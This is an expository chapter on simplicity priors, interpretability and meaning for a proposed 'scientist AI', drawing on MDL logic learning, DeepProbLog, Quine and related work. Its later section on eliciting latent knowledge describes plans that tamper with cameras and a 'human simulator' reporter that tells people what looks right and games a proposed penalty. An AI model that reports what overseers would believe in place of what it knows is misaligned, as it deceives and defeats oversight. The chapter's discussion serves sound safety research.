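People seem to prefer short rules too. In 2008 Noah Goodman and his colleagues published a model of human concept learning called "rational rules". Its prior comes from a grammar that builds logical formulas by random choices. In a simplified version, the grammar picks one of eight features at random, then tosses a coin to decide whether to stop or add another. "Red" has a probability of 1/8 × 1/2 = 1/16, which is 4 bits, and "red and large" has 1/256, which is 8 bits. The model allows for a few misleading examples and averages over formulas. Its predictions agreed well with people's judgements in several well-known experiments. That people share the preference doesn't make it correct. Ellis's system, whose prior he had fitted to human judgements, repeated human mistakes.

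Logic programs offer a better test, because researchers can check whether short rules go on to predict new cases. Earlier, one mislabelled example was enough to make a learner reject the correct definition of a grandparent and accept a wrong one. Hocquette, Niskanen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning MDL Logic Programs from Noisy Data*, deal with such errors in a system called MaxSynth, which builds on Popper. It minimises a simple cost:

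cost = number of literals + negative examples wrongly covered + positive examples missed

In the earlier family, somebody had wrongly listed "Ada is a grandparent of Cleo" as a negative example, which left Ben and Eli as the only positive example. We can extend this example with ten more correctly labelled pairs, where nobody recorded the parents of five of the grandparents.

| Theory | Cost with one positive example | Cost with eleven |
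|---|---|---|
| No rule at all | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 11 = 11 |
| Correct rule | 3 + 1 = 4 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| Wrong rule, which requires a recorded parent | 4 + 0 = 4 | 4 + 5 = 9 |

With one example, having no theory and listing the example as an exception scores best. Once there are eleven examples, the correct rule scores best, even though one pair is mislabelled.

The cost also makes it safe to prune the search again. Each literal adds one point to the cost, and each positive example a rule covers subtracts one. If a rule covers only three positive examples, a narrower version with more than three literals can't be part of the best theory. Hocquette and colleagues prove that this pruning never removes the best theory and that MaxSynth always finds it. They report that MaxSynth handles moderate noise (30%) and that the new pruning can cut learning time by 99%.

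These points only roughly approximate bits, since one mistake counts the same as one literal whether there are ten examples or ten thousand. *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (Sharma, Dumančić and colleagues, 2025) computes the length of the whole message. In its worked example, a learner must guess a property of the numbers 0 to 9 after seeing that 2 and 5 have it and 3 doesn't. The candidate rule is that prime numbers have the property.

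| Part of the message | Bits |
|---|---|
| The condition "prime" | 2.0 |
| How reliable the rule is for primes and for other numbers | 6.5 |
| How many of the three examples are prime | 3.6 |
| Which three of the four primes they are | 2.0 |
| Which of them have the property, if the rule is right 88% of the time | 3.4 |
| Total | 17.5 |

The rule takes only 2 of the 17.5 bits, and most of the rest describe how far to trust it. "Prime" takes 2 bits because, by the paper's count, it appears in 4 of 16 background facts. (The paper lists only 14 facts, which would make it 1.8 bits.) Conditions that apply more often take fewer bits, so the prior favours general rules. The fourth row penalises rules that are too general. If a rule covered all ten numbers, there would be 120 ways to choose three of them, so that row would take 6.9 bits. For the same reason, 16, 8, 2 and 64 suggested powers of two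 rather than even numbers. This penalty lets the method learn from positive examples alone.

Sharma and colleagues report that their method generally does about as well as MaxSynth's scoring method on noisy data, and better when examples are few or mostly of one kind. Part of this advantage may come from assuming, before seeing any data, that a good rule misclassifies about one example in ten.

The largest comparison so far, *An Empirical Comparison of Cost Functions in Inductive Logic Programming* (Hocquette and Cropper, 2026), gives less support to brevity as such. It used Popper to find the best possible theory under each of seven costs, on more than 1,000 tasks from over 20 domains. No cost was best everywhere, but description length and training error, which ignores length, did best overall. Choosing the smallest theory sometimes improved and sometimes worsened predictions on new cases.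 Description length did poorly when there were few positive examples, as in the first column of the grandparent table.

Hocquette and Cropper separate two versions of Occam's razor, following Pedro Domingos. The first, which is widely accepted, is that people should choose the simpler of two theories that will predict equally well, because simplicity is useful in itself. The second is that if two theories fit the past equally well, the simpler one will probably predict better. Hocquette and Cropper call this generally incorrect, and a length-based prior depends on something close to it. The evidence suggests that a preference for short theories rests on an assumption about the domain, which holds in some domains and not in others. It doesn't refute the scientist AI's use of such a prior, because the Popper system had to pick one theory for each task and a scientist AI would average over many.

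### The length of a sentence

For theories in ordinary language, the simplest measure of length is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments that language models read and write. With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens that all have equally long codes, each token takes 16 bits. "Ferns here wilt from draughts" and "Ferns here wilt from gnomes" then start with roughly equal probability, even though the second is much less plausible. The measure also penalizes qualifiers. If "usually" is one token, adding it to a rule divides the prior by 65,536, although the qualified rule is more likely to be true.

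Another measure of a theory's complexity is −log₂ of the probability a language model gives the sentence, which is a number of bits. Mentioning gnomes then adds many bits, while "usually" adds only a few. Domke's method scores programs in the same way. The model contributes background knowledge that a token count could not. But its probabilities measure what people tend to write, so familiar and fluent claims get short codes whether or not they are true, and an awkward translation of a claim gets a longer code than the original. A scientist AI that took its prior from such a model would reintroduce the confusion between "people write X" and "X is true" that its designers set out to remove.

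Suppose the model that had read only medical texts from 1980 gives "stress" a probability of 1/4 and "bacteria" a probability of 1/4,096 after "Stomach ulcers come from", or 2 bits and 12 bits respectively. If each new patient's record is twice as probable under the bacterial explanation, ten patients make the two explanations equally probable. Evidence can easily overcome a gap of this size, provided that someone proposes the bacterial explanation. The risk is greater if the model has already read those patients' records, because its prior then reflects them and multiplying by the likelihood counts the same evidence twice.

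Bengio suggests using existing knowledge without a language model's biases by giving a known theory's index in "the encyclopedia of human knowledge", for example by citing a scientific paper. In an encyclopedia with eight million entries, 23 bits are enough to identify any entry, however long it is. New theories would be shorter if they built on existing concepts instead of defining many of their own. This resembles Goodman's preference for entrenched words, and it favours theories that people can follow.

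It also favours ideas that people already have. The entry on phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things, takes as few bits as the entry on oxygen, so only data can separate them. A radically new theory that needs 323 bits would start 300 bits behind any theory with an entry, and to catch up it would need 300 observations that each favour it by two to one. Adding an encyclopedia also changes the language, so the constant in the invariance theorem could be as large as the encyclopedia, which may run to billions of bits, and the theorem would then offer no practical reassurance.

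### One theory in many wordings

A prior over sentences also divides each hypothesis's probability among its paraphrases. Suppose a language model gives a total probability of 0.3 to the hypothesis that direct sun caused the wilting, split evenly among 30 wordings, and 0.1 to the hypothesis that draughts caused it, split evenly between two. Each sentence about draughts then has a probability of 0.05, and each sentence about sun has 0.01, although sun is three times as probable overall. A system that looks for the single most probable sentence would choose the less probable hypothesis, because the sun hypothesis can be worded in more ways.

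Adding up the probabilities of a hypothesis's wordings solves this when they come from a language model, because the model divides each hypothesis's probability among its wordings. With token counts, adding up the wordings favors hypotheses that are easy to rephrase. Each wording gets its full weight from its length, so a hypothesis with 32 equally short wordings would gain a factor of 32, or 5 bits. The sampler in the earlier example overrated sun for this reason. For token counts, it makes more sense to use only the shortest wording of each hypothesis.

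In the 2026 design, different wordings of a theory don't compete for probability, because equivalent causal models can all be true together. Equivalent models should therefore have the same probability, but a prior based on length alone would give a 60-bit program 1/1,024 of the probability of an equivalent 50-bit program. Bengio and colleagues point out that the system has to learn which programs are equivalent. No general procedure can decide this for every pair, so some equivalent theories will probably end up with different probabilities.

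### Theories that are cheap to use

In the examples so far, somebody could compute how well a theory fits the data. A scientist AI would often have to estimate this with its own neural network, so Bengio and colleagues expect it to prefer theories that take little computation to use. A very detailed theory typically gives high probability to only a few of the many possible outcomes. A network with limited computing power may fail to identify those outcomes and so underestimate how well the theory fits.

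In their example, quantum physics loses to chemistry in this way when a molecule is too large for exact calculation. Suppose the equations of quantum physics take 1,000 bits to state and the chemists' approximations, which are easier to use, take 5,000 (these figures are invented). Exact quantum predictions would leave 1 bit per measurement unexplained, chemistry would leave 2, and the network's poor estimate of the quantum predictions would leave 10.

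| Measurements of a large molecule | Quantum physics, exact | Quantum physics, as estimated | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,100 bits | 2,000 bits | 5,200 bits |
| 500 | 1,500 bits | 6,000 bits | 6,000 bits |
| 1,000 | 2,000 bits | 11,000 bits | 7,000 bits |

With unlimited computing power, quantum physics would always win. With a limited network, chemistry overtakes it after 500 measurements, except for very small molecules, where the network can do the quantum calculation well. The ranking therefore depends on the question. In larger systems, biology overtakes chemistry in the same way, but it predicts only more abstract properties, such as whether a cell will divide rather than where its atoms are. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues expected physics and chemistry to remain in competition for this reason and because data are limited.

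Limited computing power also makes the posterior harder to interpret. A theory can have a low probability because the data contradict it or because the network could not compute the theory's predictions. Bengio and colleagues use the term "computational uncertainty" for uncertainty that could be reduced with more computation but not with more data. Developers can allow for it by widening safety margins, but only if their error estimates capture the network's errors.

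An explicit penalty for computation would be easier to inspect. The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a measure of complexity that adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so that each doubling of the time adds one bit. A theory that takes a million times longer to use would be penalized by only about 20 bits, and a reader could see the penalty and dispute it. In the table, a failed estimate penalizes quantum physics by 9,000 bits after 1,000 measurements, and a reader can't tell from the total whether those bits come from the failed estimate or from a poor fit. The same could happen to a theory of how small faults in a power grid combine into a blackout. If the network can't work out how the faults combine, it will rate the theory as a bad explanation of past blackouts, and a guardrail that relies on the network will underestimate the risk of the next one.

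## What cannot be said in logic or natural language, and what does that cost?

A prior can rank only the theories that a system can write down. Some formal languages cannot state a given theory, and others can state it but make it too slow to use. Natural language can describe almost anything but leaves many details unspecified. Some knowledge, such as how to recognise a friend's face, may have no short description in any language.

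### Weak languages and slow ones

First-order logic, the standard logic of textbooks, uses "all" and "some" to talk about individuals. Logicians have proved that no single first-order formula can say, for chambers of every size, that a bill passes if most of the members present vote for it. With five members present, first-order logic can express the rule as "at least three different members vote yes", but with 101 present it needs a formula about 51 members. A learner restricted to this logic could fit a separate formula to each parliament but could not state the general rule.

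A richer language fixes this, but it can make reasoning slow. In the 1980s the computer scientists Ronald Brachman and Hector Levesque studied a small language for describing kinds of people and things, such as "someone whose children are all happy" or "someone who has a pet". A program can quickly check whether one such description implies another. Brachman and Levesque then added one feature, which lets a description pick out some of a person's children, such as "children who have a pet". With this feature, no known method can do the check quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

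Suppose all of Ada's children who have a pet are happy, and so are all of her children who have no pets other than dogs. Then all her children are happy, because the first statement covers those with a pet and the second covers those without one. To reach this conclusion, a program has to split the children into these two cases. Twenty independent splits of this kind give more than a million combinations, and in the worst case a program may have to check about that many.

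Cyc's designers chose an expressive language, which made reasoning slow, whereas rule learners like Popper keep their search manageable by excluding many theories in advance.

### Sentences without a definite likelihood

Natural language can state the voting rule in one line, but it lacks the precision a Bayesian system needs to compute a likelihood. Suppose a leaflet warns that a drug "often" causes drowsiness, and seven of ten patients in a trial become drowsy. The probability of this result is 0.27 if "often" means 70% of the time, but 0.009, about thirty times lower, if it means 30%. The system can't apply Bayes' rule to the warning until something settles the meaning of "often".

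A system could average over the two readings, which gives a likelihood of about 0.14 if they are weighted equally. This is roughly what Bengio and colleagues want from their Predictor, which should treat unresolved ambiguity as uncertainty instead of settling on one reading. The leaflet's author could also write "70%", but that claims more than "often" does. If the true rate is 55%, "70%" is false, while "often" is still arguably true.

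### Knowledge without a short description

In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that "we can know more than we can tell". His best-known example is that we can recognise an acquaintance's face among a million others but usually can't say how. He considered the objection that witnesses can convey a face to the police by assembling a good likeness from pictures of noses, mouths and other features. He replied that a witness still has to match the pictures to the face she remembers, and she can't say how she does that either.

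A network can store what the witness can't put into words, but it takes a lot of space. Suppose a network identifies which of 1,024 employees a photograph shows. If it has ten million weights of 8 bits each, writing it down takes 80 million bits. Naming one employee takes 10 bits, so even a perfect recogniser saves at most 10 bits per photograph. Under a length-based prior, the network becomes more probable than a plain list of names only after eight million photographs. Compression would lower that number, and so would using the same network in many offices, but a theory that needs millions of bits is too long to state in a sentence.

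A short theory of faces may still exist. People recognised diseases by experience before they learned to name many of the causes. But face recognition may depend on thousands of small regularities that don't reduce to a few principles, in which case a long description is the correct theory.

### Expressible in principle

The 2026 design assumes that programs of unlimited length can express a correct causal model. Bengio and colleagues base this on the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a program can carry out any step-by-step procedure. The thesis supports their assumption, but it applies equally to the face recogniser, because 80 million bits of weights with a few lines of code to multiply them are also a program.

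Bengio and colleagues also claim that, in principle, their system would lose none of a language model's predictive power. If a text begins "The ice cream", they define a statement for every possible next word, which is true if that word comes next. The probabilities of these statements are exactly what a language model predicts. The labels that separate claims from facts only add information to the data. They therefore argue that the same network design, data and computing power should be enough to match a language model's predictions. They call this an engineering requirement and have not tested it.

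If the claim holds, the system can stay accurate, but some of its knowledge may still be unreadable. "The next word is 'melted'" is clear, but nobody could list all the continuations it covers, so the Predictor has to estimate its probability directly. The knowledge behind the estimate stays in the network's weights, except for what the Explainer can put into words.

Images are harder to fit into the scheme. A photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, amounts to 24 million true-or-false statements about colour. The query language allows this in principle, but the formal design limits the length of queries the Predictor accepts. A user could describe the photograph in words instead, but that would lose most of what makes a face recognisable.

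### An opaque predictor inside a theory

The 2025 proposal allows a theory to contain the parameters of a learned predictor as a last resort. DeepProbLog, which Robin Manhaeve and colleagues introduced in 2018, gives an idea of what this looks like. It extends ProbLog by letting a neural network supply the probabilities of some facts. A well-known example adds two handwritten digits. In simplified notation:

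```
digit_net(Image, D) :: digit(Image, D).
sum(A, B, S) :- digit(A, X), digit(B, Y), S is X + Y.
```

The network gives a probability for each digit an image might show, and the second line adds the digits. Suppose the first image has a 0.9 probability of being a 3 and 0.1 of being an 8, and the second has a 0.8 probability of being a 5 and 0.2 of being a 6. The sum is then 8 with probability 0.72, 9 with 0.18, 13 with 0.08 and 14 with 0.02.

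A reader can check the rule for addition and see which inputs the network gets and what its output means in the rest of the theory. She can look at the first image, disagree that it shows a 3, and work out how much the answer would change. She can measure the network's error rate on digits she has labelled herself, or replace the network with a better one. But she can't see why the network classified that image as a 3, or predict which unusual handwriting it will misclassify.

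How much of the theory a person can inspect depends on which steps the network handles. If a theory of pneumonia uses a network only to turn an X-ray into the statement "there is fluid in the left lung", a doctor can follow every step after that. If the network goes straight from the patient's whole record to the probability of death, the theory is a graph with two boxes and an arrow, and a doctor learns almost nothing from reading it.

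Bengio and colleagues expect such theories to be rare because listing the parameters takes so many bits, but a theory could state a recipe instead: "Train a network of this design on the photographs seen so far, and use it to identify the next one." The recipe takes perhaps a few thousand bits. Its first guesses would be poor, which lowers its likelihood, but they would improve with every photograph. Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier found in 2018 that describing image labels in this incremental way took far fewer bits than a standard method that also encodes the weights. Levin's penalty for computation would do little to rule out the recipe, since a billion billion training steps would add only about 60 bits. Anyone could read the recipe, but they would learn nothing about faces from it.

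A length-based prior may therefore favour learned predictors much more often than Bengio and colleagues expect. Developers could prevent this by penalising opaque parts separately, but the prior would then favour readable theories because people want them, whether or not they are more likely to be true.

### Tables of data

How much accuracy is lost by insisting on readable models depends heavily on the kind of data. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a myth. She wrote that for tables whose columns already have a clear meaning, complicated models often do no better than simple ones once the data has been carefully prepared.

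Her main example was COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It may use more than a hundred pieces of information. Rudin compared it with a short list of rules that a program had learned from data. The list predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The list is about as accurate as COMPAS, and a defendant can check whether the court has applied it correctly.

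Rudin also argued that when many different models fit a dataset about equally well, a simple one is probably among them. That makes it easier to find a readable theory. A scientist AI would still need to keep the other models, since they may make different predictions about a new case.

Her argument applies best where people have already chosen and recorded useful concepts, such as age and prior offences, that a simple rule can use. A pixel has no comparable meaning, so a short list of rules about individual pixels would recognise very little. Readable theories can also be less accurate on ordinary numerical data. In one case, an opaque network forecast beer sales far more accurately than the program that a language model had written.

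### Models with sentences as parameters

Most statistical models of text store what they learn as long lists of numbers. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Datasets in Words*, replaced some of these numbers with short descriptions, or predicates, such as "is sports-related". A language model judges whether each predicate is true of a text. The probability of a text *x* is then

P(*x*) ∝ exp(*w*₁*φ*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*φ*₂(*x*) + …)

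Here *φᵢ*(*x*) is 1 if predicate *i* is true of the text and 0 otherwise, and *wᵢ* is its weight. In their example, "is in English" has a weight of −5 and "is sports-related" has a weight of 3. A sports report in Spanish scores 3 and an English text about cooking scores −5, so the model makes the sports report e⁸, or about 3,000, times as probable. A reader still has to interpret the weights together, as in Markov logic, but each weight belongs to a phrase.

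A program can't improve a phrase by changing it slightly, as it can with a number. The method therefore begins with numbers:

1. Represent every text as a list of numbers, using an existing neural network.
2. Stand in for each future predicate with another list of numbers, and adjust it until the model fits the data.
3. Sort a sample of texts by how closely they match this list, and ask a language model what the texts at the top have in common.
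4. Keep the description that best agrees with the numbers.
5. Find the least useful predicate, replace it in the same way, and repeat.

Zhong and colleagues tested the method on five collections of texts that people had sorted into topics. They compared each learned predicate with its closest topic using the F1 score, which is 1 if both pick out the same texts and 0 if they share none.

| Collection | Topics | F1 when a language model simply proposes predicates | F1 with the full method |
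|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 4 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| New York Times | 9 | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| DBPedia | 14 | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| Wiki | 15 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| Bills | 21 | 0.16 | 0.45 |

The scores fall as the number of topics rises, although the collections differ in other ways too. Without the numerical search in steps 2 to 4, the average F1 dropped from 0.64 to 0.56. An opaque representation thus helped find better predicates, even though none of it remained in their final wording.

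Some of the predicates only approximated the topics. For DBPedia's topic "artist", the method learned "music". Judging by the sizes of the two groups and their F1 score of 0.37, about half the articles on artists fell under "music", and these articles made up less than a third of that group. The method also used "a specific species of plant or animal" for two separate topics.

Even so, Zhong and colleagues report that their method performs as well as or better than two common alternatives, topic models and K-means clustering. Their output is also harder to read. When the researchers analysed requests to ChatGPT, a topic model described one group with the words "ar prompt description detailed", while the new method correctly described it as "requesting graphic design prompts".

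The loss of accuracy looks small here, but people had already named all the topics, so each was certain to have a phrase describing it. The benchmark therefore couldn't show what happens when the best way to group the data has no name. The method is also slow, because a language model has to judge every text against every candidate phrase.

*Verbalized Machine Learning* (2024) takes a stricter approach, requiring all of a model's parameters to be text that people can understand. The paper presents this as a strong constraint accepted in exchange for interpretability. It also lets users add what they already know about a problem by writing it down.

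### World models written as code

A world model for a game predicts what will happen after each move. In 2024 Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis presented WorldCoder, an agent that writes its world model as a Python program and corrects it when the game does something unexpected. In simple grid worlds, WorldCoder needed far less experience than agents trained by deep reinforcement learning. It could also adapt to a related environment by editing that program.

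One program for a whole game becomes hard to write as the game gets more complicated, so *PoE-World* (2025) combines many small programs. One might predict that a player in mid-air moves down, and another that a player on a ladder moves up when someone presses "up". The system multiplies their predictions together, giving more weight to the programs that have been more reliable. Each program is easy to read, but a reader has to consider several at once to work out what happens when a player jumps off a ladder.

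*PoE-World* learned from brief demonstrations of two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to plan a long route to a key before scoring any points, and the demonstration never scored. *PoE-World* was the only method in the comparison to fetch the key, and it did so again when the objects were rearranged. The reusable pieces of code probably helped, because a program about ladders still applies when the ladders have moved. But the model was far from complete. On one test of predicting the game's next state, its accuracy was 0.31, compared with 0.10 for WorldCoder.

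These programs also start from a list of objects and their positions, so they don't have to recognise a ladder on the screen. Neural world models learn directly from images. Genie 3, which Google DeepMind presented in August 2025, generates scenes that a user can move through in real time, including water and foliage that nobody has described in rules. It could keep a scene consistent for only a few minutes. If a locked door opened by itself, a developer would find no line of code to correct. A system could use a network to recognise objects and readable code to describe what they do, as DeepProbLog does with digits.

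### Adding new words

Human vocabulary grows. The botanist Wilhelm Johannsen coined the word "gene" in 1909, decades before anyone knew what genes were made of, and biologists used it to state theories that would have been very clumsy without it. A machine might similarly have useful concepts that people have no word for yet.

In a study first released in 2023, Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that became stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself. They searched the network's internal numbers for patterns that separate the lines of play it prefers from those it rejects, and kept only patterns that were both teachable and new. A pattern was teachable if a weaker version of the network chose better moves after training on examples of it. They judged whether it was new by how poorly the patterns found in human games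 accounted for it.

Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in them, and tried new positions of the same kind. All four did better after studying the moves. Four players are too few to show how widely this would work, and chess makes it easy to generate examples and check answers. But the result suggests that human experts can learn some of what a network has learned beyond human knowledge.

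The grandmasters learned the concepts from examples, much as people learn faces, without a sentence defining them. This is enough to improve someone's chess. It is less satisfactory for a theory that people need to check, because an auditor can't easily dispute a concept that exists only as a collection of positions. She could test whether she and the machine apply it to the same new positions, but she would have trouble explaining it to a colleague without showing the examples again.

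John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim proposed in 2025 that people and machines should coin new words for concepts they don't yet share. In a demonstration, they added a word to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent that word. One new word let them control the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied. Both words stand for ideas that people already had, so the experiment shows how to teach a machine a human concept, which is easier than teaching people a machine's concept, as the chess study did.

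A scientist AI whose prior favors shorter theories would have its own reason to coin words. If a definition takes 200 bits and each use of the word saves 30, the word makes the theory shorter overall from the seventh use on. p1 shortened the definition of a grandparent in this way. A person has to learn each word before she can read the theory, but the prior doesn't count that effort, so the shortest theory could contain hundreds of terms that nobody outside the system has ever used.

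## Does a sentence mean the same to the AI and to its reader?

Readers can see that they don't yet know what a newly coined word means, but they may not notice when a familiar sentence means something different to the AI. Suppose a hospital uses a scientist AI to help decide which patients can leave intensive care, and the system gives "The patient is stable" a probability of 0.95. The doctor assumes this refers to the patient's blood pressure, pulse and breathing. But the probability might instead depend on whether somebody has recently written "stable" on the chart, much as "in direct sun" could track white window frames in the earlier example. If every chart in the training data was correct, the two interpretations agree on all of it, and more data of the same kind would not reveal the mismatch. The interpretations would disagree if a nurse copied yesterday's entry forward while the patient's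 blood pressure was falling.

### Readings that fit the same evidence

The philosopher W. V. Quine made a related argument in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. She would naturally translate the word as "rabbit", but the speakers might be referring to rabbit parts still attached to each other, or to brief stages in a rabbit's life. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. To ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, she first has to decide which of their words means "same", and a different choice can make any of the translations fit their answers. Quine concluded that several ways of translating a language could fit everything its speakers would ever say and still conflict with each other. He called this the indeterminacy of translation.

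Some of this indeterminacy would be harmless in a scientist AI. If the linguist and the speakers agree about the truth of every whole sentence in every possible situation, a hunter who relies on her translation will never go wrong. The chart reading is more like "grue", the invented colour word that matches every emerald examined so far. It will give a wrong answer in a situation that is bound to occur but happens to be missing from the training data.

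Christiano, Cotra and Xu turned the harmful kind of mismatch into a research problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). They imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show if somebody carries out a plan. A program then looks for plans whose predicted pictures look good to people, and some of these plans would tamper with the cameras. The model may contain the information that the cameras were tampered with, since this helps to predict the pictures, but nobody could see it in the pictures.

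In their main example, a camera watches a diamond in a vault, and the owners want to know whether the diamond is still there. The developers train a second component, the reporter, to answer such questions from the numbers inside the prediction model. People can write the training answers only for situations that they understand themselves. Two very different reporters would get all of these answers right:

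- The direct translator finds the numbers that represent the diamond and reports what they imply.
- The human simulator works out which video the model expects, and then gives the answer that a person watching the video would give.

If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe. The chart reading is a simple human simulator.

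Some researchers have responded by ignoring what a model writes and searching the numbers inside it. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023) describes classifiers, called probes, that search for patterns that point to the truth even where the model's output is false. Bengio said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that research on eliciting latent knowledge assumes the latent variables have no names, so nobody knows where in the network to look for a belief. In his scientist AI, the variables have sentences as names, so people can ask about a belief directly, but this works only if a sentence means the same to the system as to the person asking.

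### How the 2026 design tries to fix the meaning

Bengio and colleagues give an argument with four steps.

When a nurse writes "The patient is stable", the notation uses those words both to record her claim and to state the fact itself, which the Explainer must consider as a possible cause of the claim. Bengio and colleagues expect the system to learn one shared representation for the words in both uses, because this compresses the data best.

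The fact then has to fit many other records. A French colleague's note that "le patient est stable" should support it, and a very low blood pressure reading should count against it. The fact also implies that the patient is alive and contradicts a report of a cardiac arrest. Bengio and colleagues use "semantic anchoring" to mean that a statement's meaning depends on all the evidence connected with it.

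The length-based prior should also penalize private meanings. If the system used "stable" in a nonstandard way, it would need extra bits to describe the deviation and to explain why the other records don't fit, and it would have to predict better to make up for the added length.

Finally, any remaining doubt about the intended reading should appear as uncertainty in the answer. Bengio and colleagues call this property semantic coverage, meaning that the system does not confidently exclude the intended reading unless the data logically rule it out. Suppose "The patient is stable" has a probability of 0.1 if it describes the patient's condition and 0.95 if it describes what the chart says. A system that gave these readings weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would answer 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.95, or about 0.36, and a cautious doctor would check the patient.

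The benefit depends on the weights. With a weight of only 0.01 on the patient's condition, the answer would be 0.94, and nobody would notice the doubt. The definition sets no minimum weight. The system also has to think of the intended reading before giving it any weight, which is the problem of the missing hypothesis again. And the doctor can't tell from 0.36 alone whether the doubt is about the patient's condition or the meaning of the sentence. She can find out by asking a more exact question, such as whether the patient's blood pressure has stayed above a certain level since midnight.

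The steps differ in how firmly Bengio and colleagues establish them:

| Step | Status in the 2026 paper |
|---|---|
| The same words name a claim and the fact claimed | Part of the design |
| The Explainer considers that fact whenever somebody claims it | A requirement on the design |
| The system learns the ordinary meaning for both uses | An expectation, with an informal argument |
| Facts play a central part in the most probable causal models | An assumption, with an informal argument |
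| A system with enough data and computation has semantic coverage | An assumption, with an informal argument |

Their conclusion that the system would be accurate depends on the last row. They also write that the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) "is not fully resolved", because the network might hold beliefs that the Explainer could never put into words.

### When the wrong reading is as short as the right one

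How much a wrong reading costs depends on how often the data expose it. Suppose each patient leaves four yes-or-no records: the chart entry, a blood test, whether the patient avoided emergency treatment that night, and a doctor's later letter. Half of the patients are stable. The last three records each match the patient's true condition 90% of the time, and errors in different records are independent. One theory includes the patient's condition as a hidden fact behind all four records. The other has no such fact and predicts the last three records directly from the chart. The theory with the hidden fact takes 1,000 more bits to write down. It becomes the more probable one once it has saved that many bits on the records:

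| How often the chart is right | Bits per patient with the hidden fact | Bits per patient with only the chart | Patients needed to save 1,000 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.80 | 3.04 | About 4,100 |
| 99% | 2.47 | 2.48 | About 74,000 |
| 100% | 2.41 | 2.41 | No number is enough |

The more accurate the charts are, the weaker the evidence against the chart reading. As long as they are perfect, there is no evidence against it, and the prior favours this wrong reading.

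A capable system would probably represent both the patient's chart and the patient's condition, because it needs both to predict everything else. It could still use the sentence "The patient is stable" to describe the chart. A system that used the sentence to describe the patient's condition could have the same model of the hospital and would fit the records about equally well. Compression gives the system a reason to represent the patient's condition, but we need a further argument to show that the sentence refers to it.

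The design does provide evidence against the crude chart reading. Its language already has a sentence about the chart, "The nurse wrote that the patient is stable". The data will include reports that a nurse wrote this and that it was false. If "The patient is stable" also tracked the chart, every such report would be a contradiction. The crude chart reading would therefore be unlikely to survive a large and varied dataset.

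To the AI, the sentence might mean only that a competent doctor would conclude it from the available evidence. This misreading is subtler and harder to exclude. It passes the tests of paraphrase, translation, entailment and contradiction, because a competent doctor's conclusions mostly pass them too. It also fits reports that a chart was wrong, as long as some doctor noticed, and it fails only in cases where every doctor would be fooled.

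The history of science gives some help. A system that has read both the 1980 textbooks on stomach ulcers and the later experiments has to distinguish the cause of ulcers from what doctors said about it. But it could do this by taking "the cause of ulcers" to mean whatever doctors would eventually conclude it is. Historical corrections can't rule out this interpretation, because people can only correct errors they have found.

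A scientist AI already has to model what people would say, because most of its data consist of things people wrote. A reading of a sentence that reuses this model therefore takes few extra bits to specify. A direct reading needs a translation from the system's own concepts into human ones, and the translation gets longer as those concepts move away from ours. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, an early post on the problem, starts from the hard case in which the simplest way for an AI system to answer questions is to first translate into the human's model of the world.

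Attempts to penalise the human simulator have met counterexamples. *ELK prize results*, from the Alignment Research Center, which also published the 2021 report, discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers are harder to predict or more sensitive to the prediction model's internal state. A human simulator could earn this reward by using the internal state as a random seed to pick one of the possible worlds that a person would think consistent with the video, then answering as if that world were real. Its answers would vary with the internal state but still not report what the state represents. Where simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating, this trick is also simpler and faster than translating.

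The scientist AI has an advantage over the system in the diamond example if its theories use roughly the same concepts as human scientists, as Bengio and colleagues expect. The translation into English is then short, and the direct reading takes little work. The anchoring argument is therefore strongest for ordinary subjects such as patients and ice cream, and weakest where the system has concepts that nobody has named, which is also where people would most want to learn from it.

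### Statements that nobody can observe

Doctors can check a patient's condition by measuring it, but a hospital that buys faulty monitors has no such way to check whether the manufacturer meant to mislead it. Bengio and colleagues classify intentions, thoughts and beliefs as unobservable, and say that the best anyone can generally do is infer how probable they are. They assume that the data become more and more informative, but only about what people could observe or deduce from observations.

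We may never be certain whether "The manufacturer meant to mislead the hospital" is true, but "Given the data, the probability that it meant to is below 0.2" is a mathematical claim. The prior and the data determine whether that claim is true, even if nobody has enough computing power to find out. A guardrail mostly needs claims of the second kind, so it can act on a range of probabilities, with a margin for the network's errors.

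This gives the sentence a definite probability once its meaning is fixed, but the meaning is still open. "Meant to mislead" might refer to a plan that guided what the managers did, or to what they would admit if they answered sincerely. Managers who have persuaded themselves that the monitors were fine could have followed such a plan and still sincerely deny it. Both readings explain most of the emails and testimony, and no measurement will determine which is correct. The system should spread its probability over both, but whether it does again depends on semantic coverage.

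Questions about an AI system's intentions are harder still. People learned to use "intends" for other people, whose minds resemble their own. If an engineer asks whether a new AI system intends to deceive its developers, there is little past usage to settle what the word should cover. Questions about harm are usually easier to settle, because people eventually record most deaths and accidents. Bengio and colleagues also list as a harm an AI system reducing people's ability to inspect it or shut it down. An outsider could partly verify this, but would have to decide how much of a reduction counts.

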